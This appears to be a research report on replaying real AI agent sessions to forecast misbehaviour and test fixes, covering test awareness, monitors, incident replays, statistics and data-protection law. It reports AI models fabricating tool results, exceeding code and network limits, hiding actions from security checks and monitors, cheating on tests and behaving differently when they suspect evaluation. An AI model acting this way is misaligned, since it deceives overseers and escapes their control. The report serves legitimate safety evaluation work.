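Gurram also found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. This happened largely because the test software accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same message, so the agent could finish before any response arrived. A replay with this flaw would overstate how often a model makes up tool results.

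### Did GPT-5.5 behave as forecast?

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would be slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories. OpenAI reported that nearly all the misbehaviour was low in severity and that level 3 actions were equally rare in both models. As in the GPT-5.6 forecast, some of the replayed sessions came from an unfinished version of the candidate model.

OpenAI sorted the flagged runs by situation and harmful action to see where the two models differed. GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or acted when the user had only asked a question. These findings are probably less sensitive to errors in the simulator than findings about cloud services would be. For example, if a user asks how a function works and the agent rewrites it, the grader needs only the request and the edit.

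OpenAI has not published a comparison of this forecast with GPT-5.5's real coding sessions. The GPT-5.6 card compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, but it says its severity levels are similar to those in earlier cards, not directly comparable. Checking the forecast would therefore require either grading GPT-5.5's real sessions with the monitor from April or rerunning the forecast with the new monitor.

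OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also says that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for coding sessions has relied on that reasoning, so some of the drop could be because Astra's misbehaviour is harder to detect.

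## Can a model tell a replay from real use?

A forecast from replayed sessions can be wrong if the candidate model recognises the replay as a test and changes its behaviour. On the build server, a candidate that suspected a test might ask permission before deleting anything, but delete without asking when working for a real developer. Williams and colleagues checked whether models can tell replayed ChatGPT conversations from ordinary use, but there is much less evidence for agents.

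### Three measures of suspicion

The most direct way to measure this is to show a language model, the *detector*, a finished trace in a fresh conversation and ask it to classify the trace as ordinary use or a test. This shows what the model can work out when asked, but the model may never have considered the question during the task.

A monitor can also search the model's written reasoning for *stated suspicion*, meaning any passage where the model writes that it is in a test. This catches suspicion that arises during the task, but only if the model writes it down.

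The third measure is a search for what OpenAI calls *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the work when the task doesn't mention this. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model was told not to write code and reasoned that it should comply because anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code run. A model can reason like this without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about who is watching.

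### OpenAI's results for chat

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2. They compared its real ChatGPT conversations with replays in which it continued its own earlier conversations, and with six groups of conventional tests. These included mathematics problems, programming tasks and scenarios that tempt a model to deceive. They used separate calls to GPT-5.2 as the detector.

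| Measure | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the trace as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states that it is in a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

Replaying the conversations didn't make GPT-5.2 more suspicious on any measure. Its rates of suspicion were slightly lower than in real use, although the figures for stated suspicion are based on only about 54 real responses and 21 replayed ones, out of roughly 300,000 each.

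The detector result is less impressive than it looks because the detector read almost the same material for real and replayed chats. A replayed chat is a real conversation with a new final response, and here the same model wrote both the old and new responses. The researchers had also removed personal details from the real conversations, so any traces of that removal couldn't help the detector pick out the replays. The two measures based on reasoning are a better check for the effect of these traces, because the model reasoned about the user's original text in real use but saw the cleaned version in the replay.

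The conventional tests were also easy to spot. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it wrongly classified real conversations as tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. The gap between 5% and 99% therefore shows that these tests don't look like ordinary chat. A carefully disguised conventional test might score much closer to real use.

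In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations rather than an older model's. Williams and colleagues published only one result for a change of model. When GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2, it said it was in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in real use. By the same grader's count, GPT-5.2's rate had been 10.3, so the replay also predicted the fall. GPT-5.2's earlier turns had no obvious effect on the result, though the real-use rate is based on only about 15 such responses.

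### Does suspicion change what a model does?

Whether a model can tell a replay from real use matters because suspecting a test can change how it behaves. OpenAI says that its o3 model's remarks about being in an alignment test influenced how often it misbehaved. According to Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's awareness of the test increases covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduces it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the model's awareness by editing its reasoning.

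Other results are weaker or point the other way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, which found that models often behave more safely when they say they suspect a test. The suspicion may not cause the safer behaviour, since an obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. The paper also cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues on open models, in which adding or removing such statements changed the answers little or not at all.

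*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, and the models became less deceptive. Deception fell most in Claude 4.1 Opus, by 28.0%. Rewriting a prompt can change more than its realism, so the models' suspicion that they were being tested may not explain the whole difference. Still, a safety team can't assume that such suspicion always makes a model look safer, or correct for it by adding a fixed margin to the measured rate of unsafe behavior.

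### What could expose a replayed agent session

An agent can investigate its environment by checking the server's date, opening a web address or searching the disk, whereas a chat model that answers a single message has only the text it is given. Hobbhahn reports that models search for files with names like grader.py during tests. Several features of a replay could reveal that it is not real use.

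| Sign | How it might appear on the build server | Relevant measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old dates | The newest log is months older than the date on the server's clock. | OpenAI's overall chat comparison would include any effect, but gives no separate figure. |
| Redaction placeholders | Random letters replace a customer's name. | The chat measures based on reasoning would include any effect, again with no separate figure. |
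| Unreachable services | A routine package download fails. | OpenAI found that read-only network access made simulated coding sessions more convincing. |
| Implausible simulator output | The disk has less free space after a deletion. | OpenAI's judge took the simulated session for the real one in 49.5% of pairs. |
| Earlier turns in another model's style | The trace contains commands that the candidate would have written differently. | In chat, GPT-5.4's stated suspicion was close to its rate in real use. |

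In OpenAI's judge test, the real and simulated turns followed the same prefix, so the judge couldn't use an old date or a placeholder in that prefix to identify the simulated turn.

Removing one sign of a replay can create another. For example, if the team sets the container's clock back to the day of the session but lets the simulator query a live service, the service's replies may carry today's date.

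### Coding tests built from real material

Models can often recognise invented tests for agents. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues examined four published benchmarks that test whether browser agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. They asked six models to classify 4,608 traces, and the models labelled more than half of the traces on every benchmark as tests.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to do better by starting from logs of their colleagues using Claude Code. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), they had a language model summarise each session as a task, then gave the tasks to agents in a simulated environment. They built the environment on Petri, an open tool in which an auditor model writes the user's messages and the tool responses. This method uses real material more loosely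 than a replay does, because it keeps only the gist of each session.

The models then read pairs of traces, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the one that came from a test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All the models identified the test more easily when Souly and colleagues used the same environment for scenarios in which an agent could sabotage safety research. In those scenarios, the Opus preview mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases when it could reason before answering, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

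Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the *environment*, such as a fake-looking tool response, from suspicion caused by the *task*, such as a request so dangerous that an agent may reasonably doubt anyone would make it. They argue that suspicion of the task does not harm a test if real users bring the same tasks, because the model would be just as suspicious in deployment. Replays have an advantage here because their tasks come from users.

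In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make the audit environment more realistic. They gave Petri's auditor model real system prompts (the standing instructions a product gives its model), tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In each of the 50 main audits, the auditor asked Sonnet 4.5 to repair some code without changing the tests that checked it. One of those tests was impossible to pass honestly, so the audit showed whether the model would cheat.

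For each audit, a judge saw its trace next to a real Claude Code session and chose the more realistic one. Kissane and colleagues repeated this with 25 sessions from the first author's use. They call the share of comparisons the audit wins its *realism win rate*. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

| Auditor's material | Average realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Invented by the auditor | 4.6% |
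| Real prompts, tools and codebases available | 32.8% |

With the real material, the judge flagged the environment as "too clean" much less often. It also flagged unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often, but it flagged slightly more inconsistencies between tool responses. Kissane and colleagues think this happened because the auditor had more trouble keeping track of a more complicated codebase. A replay with a tool simulator could have the same problem, because a large real repository contains more details that the simulator could contradict.

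The extra realism didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating on tests, the rate rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large. This is mildly reassuring about less realistic tests. However, the judge still identified the improved audits about two-thirds of the time, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test or in real use.

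Real material helped much less when the scenario was implausible. In an audit where the agent learned it was about to be shut down and could prevent the shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with the real prompts and code. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and then adding the real material raised it to 19.3%. For these comparisons, Kissane and colleagues added harmful and unusual conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to the coding sessions.

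Genuine conversations can look like tests too. When the judge compared real conversations with one another, it rated the harmful ones as the least realistic. Kissane and colleagues also ran a small chat replay in which Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered harmful opening messages from WildChat. About 1% of each model's responses included a stated suspicion of being tested. A replay of a dangerous session may therefore arouse suspicion even if every detail is authentic, but the original request might have too.

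### Suspicion that a model doesn't state

The main objection to relying on low rates of stated suspicion is that a model can recognise a test without writing this down. For example, in two of OpenAI's own conventional tests, one with questions about literature and one about checking long documents, the detector identified at least 99.6% of the traces as tests, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned a test or oversight.

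Models can also get better at recognising tests while saying less often that they suspect one. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models.

| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned a test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Unprompted remarks alone would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests. OpenAI had a similar difficulty interpreting results from o3. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, later training cut the share of runs in which it reasoned about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share in which it misbehaved from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to keep quiet about oversight.

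Researchers have tried to detect unstated suspicion in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn an activation into a written explanation, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that explanation. A closer match between the rebuilt activation and the original indicates a better explanation.

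In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, these explanations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never stated any. The share was 26% on the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. Unstated suspicion therefore seems to be common in tests and rare in ordinary use. Anthropic gives no figure for replayed sessions, which would most directly answer the objection. It warns that the explanations are sometimes wrong and can include details that appear nowhere in the text.

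Donnelly and colleagues tested three other families of methods for reading activations. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They then checked whether the methods could predict when the sign would appear, and none did so reliably. But the model mostly added the sign on exam-like questions. On two tests for agents, the sign appeared in at most about 1% of runs unless the instructions described the session as a test, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents.

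There is a better reply to the objection, and it doesn't require anyone to detect hidden suspicion. A model can react only to what it receives. Let b(x) be the probability that it misbehaves when it receives input x, including any effect of suspicion, stated or not. Its rate of misbehaviour is then

r = the average of b(x) over all the inputs it receives.

If a replay supplies the same inputs as real use, in the same proportions, this average is the same in both, however suspicious the model is. A replayed chat nearly meets this condition, apart from removed details and any differences in the surrounding software. An agent replay is further from meeting it, because every simulated tool response or unreachable service can add something that real use wouldn't contain.

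The effect on the measured rate of misbehavior depends on which replays contain signs that they are replays. Suppose an agent would misbehave in 10 of every 10,000 real sessions, and 10% of the replays contain a sign that makes it behave perfectly. If those replays are a random selection, the measured rate falls from 10 to 9 per 10,000. If they include every session in which the agent would have misbehaved, the measured rate falls to zero. The second case is a serious concern for coding agents, because their most damaging actions often involve outside services.

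Comparing behaviour directly would reveal such an effect even if the model never mentioned a test. OpenAI found a close match when GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions, which is some evidence that the simulation didn't change the model's behaviour much. This doesn't rule out the same problem in a later model that is better at recognising tests, or in severe actions too rare for the comparison to measure.

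## Can replaying an incident show that a fix works?

Suppose the agent on the build server deletes a colleague's unfinished work. The team restores the snapshot, adds a fix and runs the agent again, and it deletes only the cache. How much the team learns depends on the kind of fix. If they repaired ordinary code, such as the deletion tool, a single cut-point replay like those of Chawla and Koul can show whether the new code blocks the recorded command. If they retrained the model or changed its instructions, the agent might have behaved well this time even without the fix.

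### OpenAI's replay of a long-running model

OpenAI described such a replay in July 2026. The company had trained a model to work on its own for long periods, and a limited group of staff used it under monitoring. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. In one case it published its results on a public site, despite instructions to post them only to an internal channel. In another it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted, and hid part of what it was doing from a security check.

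OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep following instructions through long sessions, and gave users more control. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it, because a series of actions can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable.

To evaluate the monitoring, OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of rebuilt environments. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every one they missed had low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

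The report doesn't give the number of environments or runs, the share of actions caught, or any results from rerunning the same environments with the old safeguards as a control. OpenAI writes "considerably more" but doesn't explain what it compared. OpenAI also cautions that the model may not attempt the same action in a replay.

The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. One of the missed actions was the command described earlier that would have killed every process the agent had permission to kill. It did no damage because it timed out. If OpenAI based its ratings on the outcome, a low rating may partly reflect luck.

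A team can compare two monitors more reliably by running both on the same recorded sessions, so that any difference in the results comes from the monitors. The recordings should include sessions that went well, because a monitor that paused every session would get a perfect score on incidents alone. OpenAI says it made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

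*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured such false alarms in a simulated retailer's back office. Five models each supervised 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, and could replace one action in each run. They intervened in nearly all the failing runs, but each also intervened in 1 to 8 of the successful ones. Four of the models were also asked to correct runs after being told that they had failed. GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at this than at correcting runs in progress, while the other three showed no clear difference. Still, a fair test should show the monitor an incident step by step, without revealing how it ends.

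### How many clean replays are enough?

If an agent repeats a mistake with probability p in each replay, and the replays are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that repeats its mistake 20% of the time would get through five replays cleanly about a third of the time with no fix at all. To find the highest recurrence rate that is still plausible after n clean replays, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

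p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Replays with no failure | Highest plausible recurrence rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

After 20 replays without the mistake, the agent could still make it in up to about one session in seven. That limit applies only to the environment the team replayed.

Showing that a fix has lowered the rate takes more runs, because the old rate is uncertain too. Suppose the old system repeats the mistake in 20% of replays and the repaired one in 5%. The team needs about 75 runs of each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only 20 runs of each, the team should expect about four failures from the old system and one from the new. But even if the fix had no effect, five failures among the 40 runs would be split at least that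 unevenly about a third of the time.

Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point change requires about 100 runs per scenario. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15, so 150 runs in one environment would cost $750 to $2,250. Runs that last for days could cost far more, which gives developers a strong reason to stop after a few.

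Bhardwaj recommends adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to decide between pass and fail. A team can also save money by checking the results after each run and stopping once the evidence is strong enough under a rule chosen in advance. This reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments on three ordinary business and programming scenarios.

### Failures that disappear without a fix

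A team replays an environment because something went wrong there, so the replay is likely to go better even without a fix. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of acting unsafely in each of 1,000 similar environments. It will act unsafely in about 100 of them. If the team replays those 100 once each with nothing changed, about 90 will go well. If the team had added a useless safeguard before the replay, it would appear to have prevented 90% of the incidents. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme the next time because chance contributed to the first result.

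To correct for this, the team has to replay the old system from the same starting point and compare its results with the new system's. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made this comparison for multi-agent systems. They restored failed runs to a step that contained an error, keeping the step as it was in one version and replacing it with a correction written by another model in the other. Each row of the table covers 50 failed runs.

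| System and type of task | Succeeded when replayed unchanged | Succeeded with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, multiple-choice questions | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| MathChat, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school mathematics | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

The corrections account for almost all of MetaGPT's recoveries, but for MathChat's school mathematics the difference of 7.3 points could be due to chance. Without the unchanged replays, the corrections would seem to work about equally well in both cases. A successful run can also fail by chance when it is repeated. When Huang and colleagues replayed another system's successful runs unchanged on a set of general-assistant tasks, only 36.7% succeeded again.

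Choosing only failures that have happened more than once doesn't fully solve the problem. Canale and Soulis looked for tasks that an agent failed in at least two of three attempts. They found only three such tasks for one of their stronger agents. When they replayed those failures unchanged, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time.

Canale and Soulis compare every correction with a *paired placebo*, in which they restore the same step, repeat the agent's original action and let the agent continue. In one case, a proposed correction led to no successes in five runs, while the original action led to three. A team that looked only at the corrected runs would have called the correction useless, when it may have made things worse.

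These experiments concern failed tasks, so they don't show how often an unsafe action would disappear on a second run. The rate for failed tasks varied greatly between systems, so a team has to measure the rate for unsafe actions on its own system.

Running the old system in the rebuilt environment also checks the environment itself. If the old system never repeats its mistake there, the environment may lack whatever led to the incident, and a clean result for the new system is little evidence that the fix works. But the old system could do harm again during this test, so the team has to isolate the environment from everything real.

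### Freezing the session before the risky decision

A team can make the mistake more likely to recur by replaying the recorded steps up to just before it happened and running only the rest live. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Repair or Resample?* on 536 recorded failures of multi-agent systems. The same failure recurred 67.97% of the time when they reran the whole task, and 80.78% of the time when they replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point.

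Luan and colleagues found that rerunning the whole task, with or without feedback on what had gone wrong, repaired at most 6.90% of the failures within three attempts. Most full reruns that avoided the original failure still didn't complete the task, so a safety team has to check for new kinds of harm as well as the old one. Freezing the steps before the recorded decision also hides the benefit of any fix that would act during those steps. For example, the repaired agent might have asked the developer which directories mattered, in which case it would never have reached that decision.

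*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests the safety of models' actions from fixed points in traces. It cuts each trace where the risk first appears and, in some cases, again just before the agent acts on it. In a smart-home example, a user asks an agent to switch off devices. The first cut tests whether the agent recognises that some should stay on, and the second tests whether it uses the list of devices it has retrieved to leave the refrigerator and the security camera on. Every model continues from the same cut with one written thought and one action, and a panel of three language models votes on whether the action is safe.

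The researchers also changed one feature of the situation at a time, such as the number of people affected or whether anyone could review the action before it took effect. Where possible, they wrote a matching pair of scenarios. In one, the agent can carry out the request safely, and in the other, any way of fulfilling it causes the harm. A team testing a fix needs a similar pair, because an agent that refuses everything would do well on the second scenario, but the first would reveal that it refuses unnecessarily.

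The test has 1,249 items, and Shang and colleagues ran 20 models on it. The table gives the range of unsafe-action rates within two groups of models.

| Models | No safe way to fulfil the request | Safe way available |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general-purpose models | 26.8% to 40.0% | 5.4% to 7.4% |
| Other general-purpose models with downloadable weights | 57.9% to 82.6% | 12.0% to 21.5% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when they had no safe way to do what the user asked. The leading models were good at taking a safe route when one existed, but much worse at recognising that they should stop or suggest something else.

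When Shang and colleagues removed the opportunity for review, 45 of the 86 cases in which a model had originally acted safely became unsafe. Some of these might have changed on a simple repeat, since the researchers had selected cases with a safe first result. But increasing the number of people affected turned only 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A team that has repaired an agent therefore has reason to replay the incident without the confirmation step, even if the agent passes with it in place.

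The percentages don't estimate how often agents act unsafely in real use, because the 157 source records are curated test cases from R-Judge, an existing benchmark of risky situations, rather than deployment logs, and language models wrote the variations. Errors in the safety verdicts could also obscure a small improvement. In a check, a larger panel of five judges agreed with people on 66 of 84 actions. The test covers only the next decision, so it can't show whether an agent that acts safely at first tries something worse later.

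### Fixes that fit only past incidents

A fix *overfits* if it prevents the recorded incident but not similar ones. For example, the build-server team might instruct the agent never to delete the directory that held their colleague's work. The agent would then pass every replay of the incident but could still delete someone else's files.

One way to avoid this is to find out what caused the incident before choosing a fix. Anthropic investigated incidents in which its Claude models took harmful actions on the real internet during cybersecurity tests, and found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to make clear that the systems were real, but the model still continued, so clearer wording alone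 would probably not have prevented that incident.

A team can also test the fix on situations that have the same cause of failure but different details. *ProbeAgent* (2026) calls these "sibling" tasks. If an agent analysed a spreadsheet file and forgot to save the result, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result. The method counts each sibling environment only once, however often the error recurs there, so repeated runs of one task aren't mistaken for evidence about many tasks.

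OpenAI uses a similar safeguard when it tests GPT-6 Astra against prompts designed to make it ignore its safety rules. A model that wasn't used to generate the training data wrote half the prompts. OpenAI also warns that the older models score poorly partly because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat them. The same bias affects any test built from an old model's incidents, since a new model can score better just by failing in different situations.

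In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent research group. OpenAI then used the incident as the basis for a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the product, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and that Astra never did.

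Unlike the July replay, this result includes a comparison with an older system, and the difference is large. But the announcement doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI revised it to clarify how a test related to the Hugging Face incident was connected to Astra's training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Astra improved less in OpenAI's simulation of everyday internal coding tasks, described earlier, where the number of more serious flags roughly halved. The two tests measure different things, but the smaller improvement is a reason not to expect a perfect score on an incident test to carry over to ordinary work.

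OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the long-running model. It says that improving on the tests built from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. If so, those tests measure something more general than the incidents. But OpenAI doesn't give rates of unsafe behaviour from before and after, and it changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls in the same period, so the report doesn't show which change helped. OpenAI also says it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but it doesn't say how many sessions that covered. To test the claim, OpenAI could keep some incidents out of training and check whether versions of the model that do better on those incidents also misbehave less in later use.

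## Whose sessions may be recorded and reused?

A developer who keeps an incident as a test has to store a copy of someone's session, often long after the work is finished. The person who asked the agent to free space on the build server may have agreed to this by accepting the agent's terms of use. But the trace and snapshot may also contain the employer's code, a colleague's unfinished work and a directory named after a customer, and neither the colleague nor the customer agreed to have their information stored.

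### The people in a trace

| Person or organisation | What the recording may contain | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Requests, complaints, working habits | The provider's terms, usually with a privacy setting |
| The employer | Code, server settings, passwords | A business contract, or nothing if the employee used a personal account |
| Third parties | Emails, customer records, names in files | Nothing |

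Anthropic applies its consumer rules to Claude Code whenever someone uses it through a personal plan, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. An employee who uses a personal plan at work can therefore put the company's code under a privacy setting that the company doesn't control.

Agents also read far more of other people's material than a chat user normally pastes in. Anthropic changed its consumer privacy policy in July 2026, partly to cover longer tasks and connected apps (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). ConductAtlas has published a comparison of the old and new wording. Under the new policy, anything Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", and the user is responsible for having permission to share it. This settles who is at fault between Anthropic and the user, but a customer whose email the agent opened still gets no notice or choice.

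### What the providers' terms allow

| Account | May the provider use sessions to improve its models? | How long does it keep them? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Usually 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
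| Claude Code, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | 5 years if the user allows it, otherwise 30 days |
| Claude Code, business | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days as standard; some customers can arrange for no storage |

Anthropic's consumer rule is fairly new. The company previously trained on conversations only if users had switched the setting on, according to Wheeler (2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose, and applied the new terms only to new or resumed sessions (Anthropic, 2025).

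None of these settings lets a user allow safety testing but refuse training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) lists safety, accuracy and general capability as benefits of sharing conversations. Williams and colleagues relied on the same permission for their chat forecasts.

There is a good case for letting people choose separately whether their sessions are used for testing and for training. A replay test doesn't alter the model, but a model trained on a conversation may later repeat parts of it. Some people who refuse training might therefore accept testing. However, the two uses are hard to keep separate. OpenAI turned incidents involving its long-running model into tests and also trained the model to behave better. A developer that promised to use sessions only for testing would need a rule about what it may do with the faults it finds.

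Claude Code asks for one permission that doesn't let Anthropic train models on the session. After asking for a rating, it sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the session to improve the product. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months. The request doesn't mention safety tests. Anthropic removes access keys that match known patterns before the upload but sends source code and file contents unchanged, so a password in an unusual format could remain.

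Even after a user has opted out, Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its systems for safety review for three purposes: detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing safety research. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a two-year storage limit for sessions flagged as breaking its usage policy. Because this exception is aimed mainly at what users do, a session in which an agent deletes a colleague's work while following an innocent request may never be flagged.

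In *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI makes business customers a broader promise not to use their data for "training or improving our models" by default. Whether a safety test counts as improving a model is debatable, since the test may only measure a fault or may lead to a fix. Williams and colleagues avoided the question in their chat study by excluding all Enterprise and API traffic.

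OpenAI also tells API customers that it can withdraw the no-storage option for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, and may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag. This helps catch dangerous uses of the API, but it doesn't give OpenAI general permission to replay customers' sessions.

Short retention also limits the tests a developer can build. A company that keeps logs for 30 days could replay last month's sessions, but it couldn't keep a fixed set of sessions for comparing this year's models with next year's. When a container that OpenAI hosts for an API customer expires, OpenAI deletes the files in it, so a customer who wants a snapshot has to save one before then.

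Rules that protect third parties can remove responses that a replay needs. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors such as Google Drive from the data it uses to improve models, unless someone copies that content into the conversation. This is a narrower use of data than the privacy policy seems to permit. A replay built from such data might show the agent asking for a file and then acting on it, but not the file's contents.

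### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers *personal data*, which is any information about an identifiable person. Article 5 requires organisations to collect this data for specified purposes and bars them from reusing it for incompatible ones, a rule known as *purpose limitation*. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for every use, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a *legitimate interest* that the person's own interests and rights don't override.

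According to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for improving its models and conducting research. The privacy setting in ChatGPT is therefore a way to opt out, not a form of legal consent. People can also object to any use that rests on this basis.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out three questions for AI developers who rely on legitimate interests: whether the interest is lawful and clearly stated, whether using personal data is necessary for it, and whether the interests and rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The answer to the third depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

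A ChatGPT user who has seen the privacy setting might expect OpenAI to test new models on old conversations. The build-server team's customer has no relationship with the agent's provider and would probably be surprised by such reuse. The provider also has little need to keep the customer's name, because an invented name would usually work as well in the test.

Purpose limitation allows data to be reused for a new purpose that is compatible with the original one. Article 6 requires organisations to judge compatibility by considering the link between the two purposes, the context, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Under Article 5, scientific research counts as compatible if the researchers protect people's data properly, and the GDPR's introductory text includes privately funded work in its broad reading of research. A published study of forecasting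 methods fits this description better than a routine check before every release.

Article 89 requires researchers to avoid identifying people if the work can be done without it. Article 14 requires organisations to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A developer with thousands of traces would probably rely on that exception to avoid informing the third parties who appear in them.

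For business accounts, the customer (the *controller* under the GDPR) normally decides why to process the data, and the provider (the *processor*) follows the customer's instructions. A provider that used a customer's session to test its own next model would be choosing its own purpose, so it would become a controller for that use and need its own lawful basis, whatever the contract allowed.

OpenAI's tests of coding agents used its employees' sessions, which avoids exposing customers' work. But consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and an employee may not feel free to refuse an employer, so an employer in Europe would usually need another legal basis for using the sessions. Employees' sessions could still contain emails or records from people outside the company.

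### When does a scrubbed trace count as anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, but removing names isn't enough to make a trace anonymous. If someone could still link the trace to a person using other information, it is *pseudonymous* and remains personal data. Recital 26 of the GDPR requires considering every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, taking account of cost, time and available technology. An unchanged trace can therefore become easier to link to a person as search tools and language models improve.

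Opinion 28/2024 applies this reasoning to AI models rather than to logs. The Board says that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Regulators have to decide this case by case. An attacker can get personal data more easily from a fixture than from a model because the fixture stores the text itself.

Scrubbed text can still reveal personal details about the person who wrote it. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues asked language models to infer facts such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and ordinary anonymisation tools did not prevent such guesses.

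In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. A language model with web search linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications, which was sometimes enough to identify the interviewee.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues tried to match anonymous text to the right person among many candidates. Their method found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its answers correct, while the best method without language models found almost none.

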